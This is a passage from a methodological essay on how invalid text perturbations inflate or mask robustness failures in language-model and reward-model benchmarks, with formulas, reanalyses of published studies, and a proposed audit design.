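When a multiple-choice question with $k$ options loses essential information, the model has to guess, so the false drop is $v(a - 1/k)$. Romanou and colleagues report that edits to individual words lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 7.1 to 9.4 points for seven other models. Each figure is the drop from the worst such edit on each benchmark, averaged over six benchmarks.

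GPT-5 judged 0.2% of the riskiest edits invalid. At that rate, invalid edits would lower the measured accuracy of a model that scores 90% on four-option questions by about 0.1 points. If the true rate is closer to the 6% suggested by the disagreement between GPT-5 and the human experts, they would lower it by 3.9 points, which is more than half of Claude's drop but not all of it.

The same applies to average scores. In one experiment in *Reward Under Attack*, the researchers trained a small language model with a Skywork PRM as its only source of reward. Training raised the average reward on new competition problems from 0.246 to 0.641, but it fell to 0.472 when the researchers had the trained model's solutions rephrased. They attribute this drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style.

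The estimate of the share due to style assumes that rephrasing left the solutions as good as before. If 10% of the rephrasings had made solutions with an average reward of 0.641 worthless, this would explain 0.064 of the fall and cut the share due to style to 27%. But the language model solved at most about 4% of its training problems, so most of its solutions probably had little quality to lose. Damage from rephrasing is therefore a weaker objection here than for a test that starts with good responses.

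### Why bad perturbations collect among the flips

Invalid perturbations make up a much larger share of the changed verdicts than of the whole test. Take 1,000 pairs with 10% invalid, and suppose that the verdict flips on 93% of the invalid pairs and 8% of the valid ones. That gives 93 flips from the 100 invalid pairs and 72 from the 900 valid pairs. The invalid share of the flips is

$$\frac{93}{93+72} = 56\%.$$

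Most of the flips come from invalid perturbations, so someone who reads only the flips might dismiss the whole benchmark, even though 90% of its perturbations are valid. The invalid share of the flips is higher for robust models, rising to 84% if only 2% of the valid pairs flip.

The 44% false-alarm rate in *AEON* can't serve as $v$ in the formulas above because it applies only to apparent errors. If it holds for all 3,262 of them, about 1,435 of the 8,000 test cases, or 18%, had a changed label and also produced an apparent error. The true invalid share would then be at least 18% and could be much higher, because nobody read the cases in which the software's answer stayed the same. The paper gives 1,435 as the number of genuine errors, but this appears to be the number of false alarms, which would leave 1,827 genuine errors.

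### When a bad perturbation hides a fault

Invalid perturbations can also make a fragile model look robust. If a rewrite reverses which response is better and the model still scores the same one higher, the model is now wrong, but the test counts it as correct.

A change in the quality gap between two responses can hide a reward model's fault even when the original label is still correct. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 0.5 points above the rejected one, and a harmless change of tone lowers the chosen response's score by 0.8 points. This fault alone would reverse the ranking. But if the rewriter also drops a necessary step from the rejected response, lowering its score by 1 point, the chosen response leads by 0.7 points and the model passes the test.

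This may have happened in *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which audits 26 reward models and measures changes in confidence as well as in verdict. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response wins. For each type of perturbation, the researchers subtract the confidence after the edit from the confidence before it, then divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. The resulting effect size is positive when confidence falls.

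On the Chat part of RM-Bench, another benchmark of preference pairs, one Skywork model had an effect size of −0.382 when the responses were expanded and −0.489 when they were restructured in Markdown, which means its confidence in the chosen responses rose. Perhaps expansion added useful detail to good responses and more mistakes to bad ones, which would widen the true gap in quality. The model might also just give the expanded chosen responses higher scores for their layout. The researchers also use a statistical test to check whether confidence fell by more than chance would explain, but it detects only falls, so it flags neither case.

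Statistical significance doesn't solve the problem of invalid perturbations. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a fall in confidence, but the fall may still be the right response to damaged text. Consider a faultless model with the same confidence $c$ on every original pair. Its confidence in the old label falls by $2c-1$ on a reversed pair and stays the same on a valid one. The average fall is $v(2c-1)$ and the standard deviation is $(2c-1)\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, so the effect size is

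$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}},$$

whatever the value of $c$. Ties give the same result. With 10% invalid perturbations, the effect size is 0.33, and a large enough sample would make it highly significant. Real confidence varies from pair to pair, which lowers the figure, so the formula gives an upper limit on what invalid perturbations can do to a faultless model.

For synonym swaps, the largest effect size among the 26 models was 0.449. Invalid swaps could in principle produce an effect this large if they made up 17% of the total. Zang and colleagues introduce the altered responses as semantically equivalent to the originals, but later list synonym swaps among the edits that "alter the semantic core of the response". If the later description is right, some loss of confidence is appropriate.

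However, five reward models lost almost no confidence under synonym swaps, or even gained some, which would be odd if many swaps had reversed which response was better. The researchers also used ten of the reward models to train language models, once in a clean setting and once with perturbed prompts and responses. Reward models with higher effect sizes tended to produce language models that were harmed more by the perturbed training (rank correlation −0.881). The differences between reward models therefore seem real, even if invalid perturbations inflate the effect sizes.

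### What a checker leaves behind

Filtering reduces the share of invalid perturbations but rarely brings it to zero. A checker's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of invalid perturbations that it rejects. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of valid perturbations that it approves.

Give a checker 1,000 perturbations, 100 of them invalid, and let its sensitivity be 80% and its specificity 95%. It rejects 80 invalid perturbations and 45 valid ones. Of the 875 that remain, 20 are invalid, so the invalid share has fallen from 10% to 2.3%. In terms of odds,

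$$\frac{v_{\text{after}}}{1-v_{\text{after}}} = \frac{v}{1-v}\times\frac{1-Se}{Sp}.$$

The last fraction is the probability that an invalid perturbation passes, divided by the probability that a valid one does. In the example it is 0.21. *AEON*'s filter cut false alarms from 44% to 26.2%, which implies a fraction of 0.45, so an invalid test case was still nearly half as likely to pass as a valid one.

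A checker's rejection rate also isn't the invalid share. The checker in the example rejects 12.5% of the perturbations, although only 10% are invalid. If $q$ is the rejection rate, then

$$q = v\,Se + (1-v)(1-Sp), \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Here it gives $(0.125 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.10$, the true share.

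The correction depends heavily on sensitivity when rejections are rare. GPT-5 rejected 5 of the 2,400 altered questions in Brittlebench, but that rate alone isn't enough to determine how many were invalid. Assuming GPT-5 never rejected a valid question, the invalid share was 0.4% if it caught half of the invalid ones and 5.2% if it caught one in 25.

The correction also becomes unstable when $Se + Sp$ is close to 1, because the checker then rejects valid and invalid perturbations at nearly the same rate. It can give a negative share when the checker rejects fewer items than its assumed specificity predicts. To estimate sensitivity, people have to find or plant enough invalid perturbations of the kind the generator produces.

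### How many perturbations to read

If a share $v$ of the perturbations is invalid, the chance that $n$ random ones are all valid is $(1-v)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still consistent with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$v_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten examples, that is about 26%. The last column shows how far that share of invalid perturbations could lower the accuracy of a fully robust model that starts at 93%, if every invalid perturbation reversed the ranking.

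| Random examples read, all valid | Invalid share could still be | Possible false drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 22.3 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 6.2 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.5 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.9 |

Dev and colleagues picked their ten samples per benchmark by hand to represent the categories in each dataset. The formula assumes random selection, so even the 26% limit doesn't strictly apply to their clean result. The reviewers read about 80 altered texts per benchmark. For 80 random texts the limit would be 3.7%, but these came from the same ten originals, so they weren't independent. That limit would also apply only to the average across all the edits, and one kind of edit could be much worse.

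The tester can choose the sample size by deciding how large a false drop is tolerable. For a model with 93% accuracy, keeping the false drop below 2 points requires an invalid share below 2.3%. Showing this takes 128 checked examples if none are invalid, or about 200 if one is. If 10 out of 200 are invalid, the estimated share is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4% to 9.0%. For reversals, that interval corresponds to a false drop of 2.1 to 7.7 points.

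### How the earlier checks compare

The earlier checks differ in sample size, question wording and item selection. The wording and selection also determine whether a check's result can serve as $v$.

| Study | Who checked | What they were asked | Items checked | Did selection depend on the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Ten crowd workers per item | Do the changes preserve the meaning? | 100 per attack and dataset | Yes, only successful attacks |
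| *AEON* | Three crowd workers per item | Same meaning? Natural? What is the right label? | 500 | Yes, only apparent errors |
| Razin and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Do the two responses have similar meaning? | All 400 | No |
| Wu and colleagues | The researchers | Whether the texts were reasonable | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Reward Under Attack* | GPT-4o, then people | Same calculations and conclusion? Any other cause for the change in reward? | All by GPT-4o; number read by people not reported | Only for the people, who read large changes in reward |
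| Shihab and colleagues | Three annotators | Whether the altered solution was valid | 500 | No, the annotators didn't know the scores |
| Dev and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, then people | Does the text have the intended label? | Ten per edit and benchmark, plus 32 agent transcripts | No, review came before scoring |
| Romanou and colleagues | GPT-5 and three experts | Is the question still answerable, with the same answer? | 2,400 by GPT-5, 840 by the experts | No |

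A ranking test of a reward model needs blind relabelling, as in *AEON*, and a selection that doesn't depend on the scores, as in the study by Shihab and colleagues. The checkers also have to say which of the two perturbed responses is better.

### An audit for a ranking test

The following design would supply what is missing.

1. Draw a random sample of perturbed pairs for each type of perturbation before anyone sees the reward model's scores. Fix its size from the false drop that would be tolerable.
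2. Show judges the prompt and both perturbed responses in random order. Hide the old label, the original text and the scores.
3. Ask which response answers the prompt better and by how much, and let the judges answer that they are equally good.
4. Mix in the original versions of the same pairs, but give each judge only one version of any pair.
5. Report the accuracy drop for the whole sample and for the pairs that stayed valid, using the same pairs before and after perturbation.

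Bharadwaj and colleagues nearly carried out the second step by having people compare the exact texts that reward models had scored. Asking people to rate the size of the quality gap between two responses helps reveal rewrites that widen it and make the test too easy.

The original pairs are necessary because judges also disagree with labels that are correct. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the rejection rates were 11.2% for unaltered film reviews and 28.1% for altered ones. The gap isn't quite the invalid share, because participants can also make mistakes on reviews whose label has changed. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the two rejection rates and people are equally accurate on reversed labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes

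$$v = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{1 - 2h_0},$$

which gives 22%. But if the attacks made reviews impossible to classify instead of reversing them, participants would have rejected the old label only half the time by guessing, and the same data would imply an invalid share of 44%. A forced choice can't separate these two possibilities, which is why the judges need the option of a tie.

Suppose judges audit 400 pairs. They confirm the old label for all 400 original pairs, then find that after perturbation the preference is reversed in 15 pairs and tied in 25.

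| Pairs | Number | Right before | Agree with old label after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 372 (93.0%) | 312 (78.0%) | 15.0 points |
| Still valid | 360 | 338 (93.9%) | 300 (83.3%) | 10.6 points |
| Reversed or tied | 40 | 34 | 12 | not meaningful |

The reward model has a real weakness, but an accuracy drop of 10.6 points is a better measure of it than 15.0. If the model also preferred the response that was better after the perturbation in 13 of the 15 reversed pairs, the original test counted those correct choices as errors.

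Removing pairs can itself bias the result. Judges are most likely to call a pair tied when the responses are close in quality, and a reward model is also most easily misled on those pairs. If the judges discard close pairs that were still valid, the accuracy drop measured after removal will be too small. Publishing the drops before and after removal, along with the judges' answers for each pair, lets readers see how much the result depends on the judges' decisions.

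With 200 pairs, two versions of each and three judges per version, checking one type of perturbation takes 1,200 judgments, which is manageable. For reWordBench, a tester could start with the paraphrases, translations and typos, where the old label is most in doubt.
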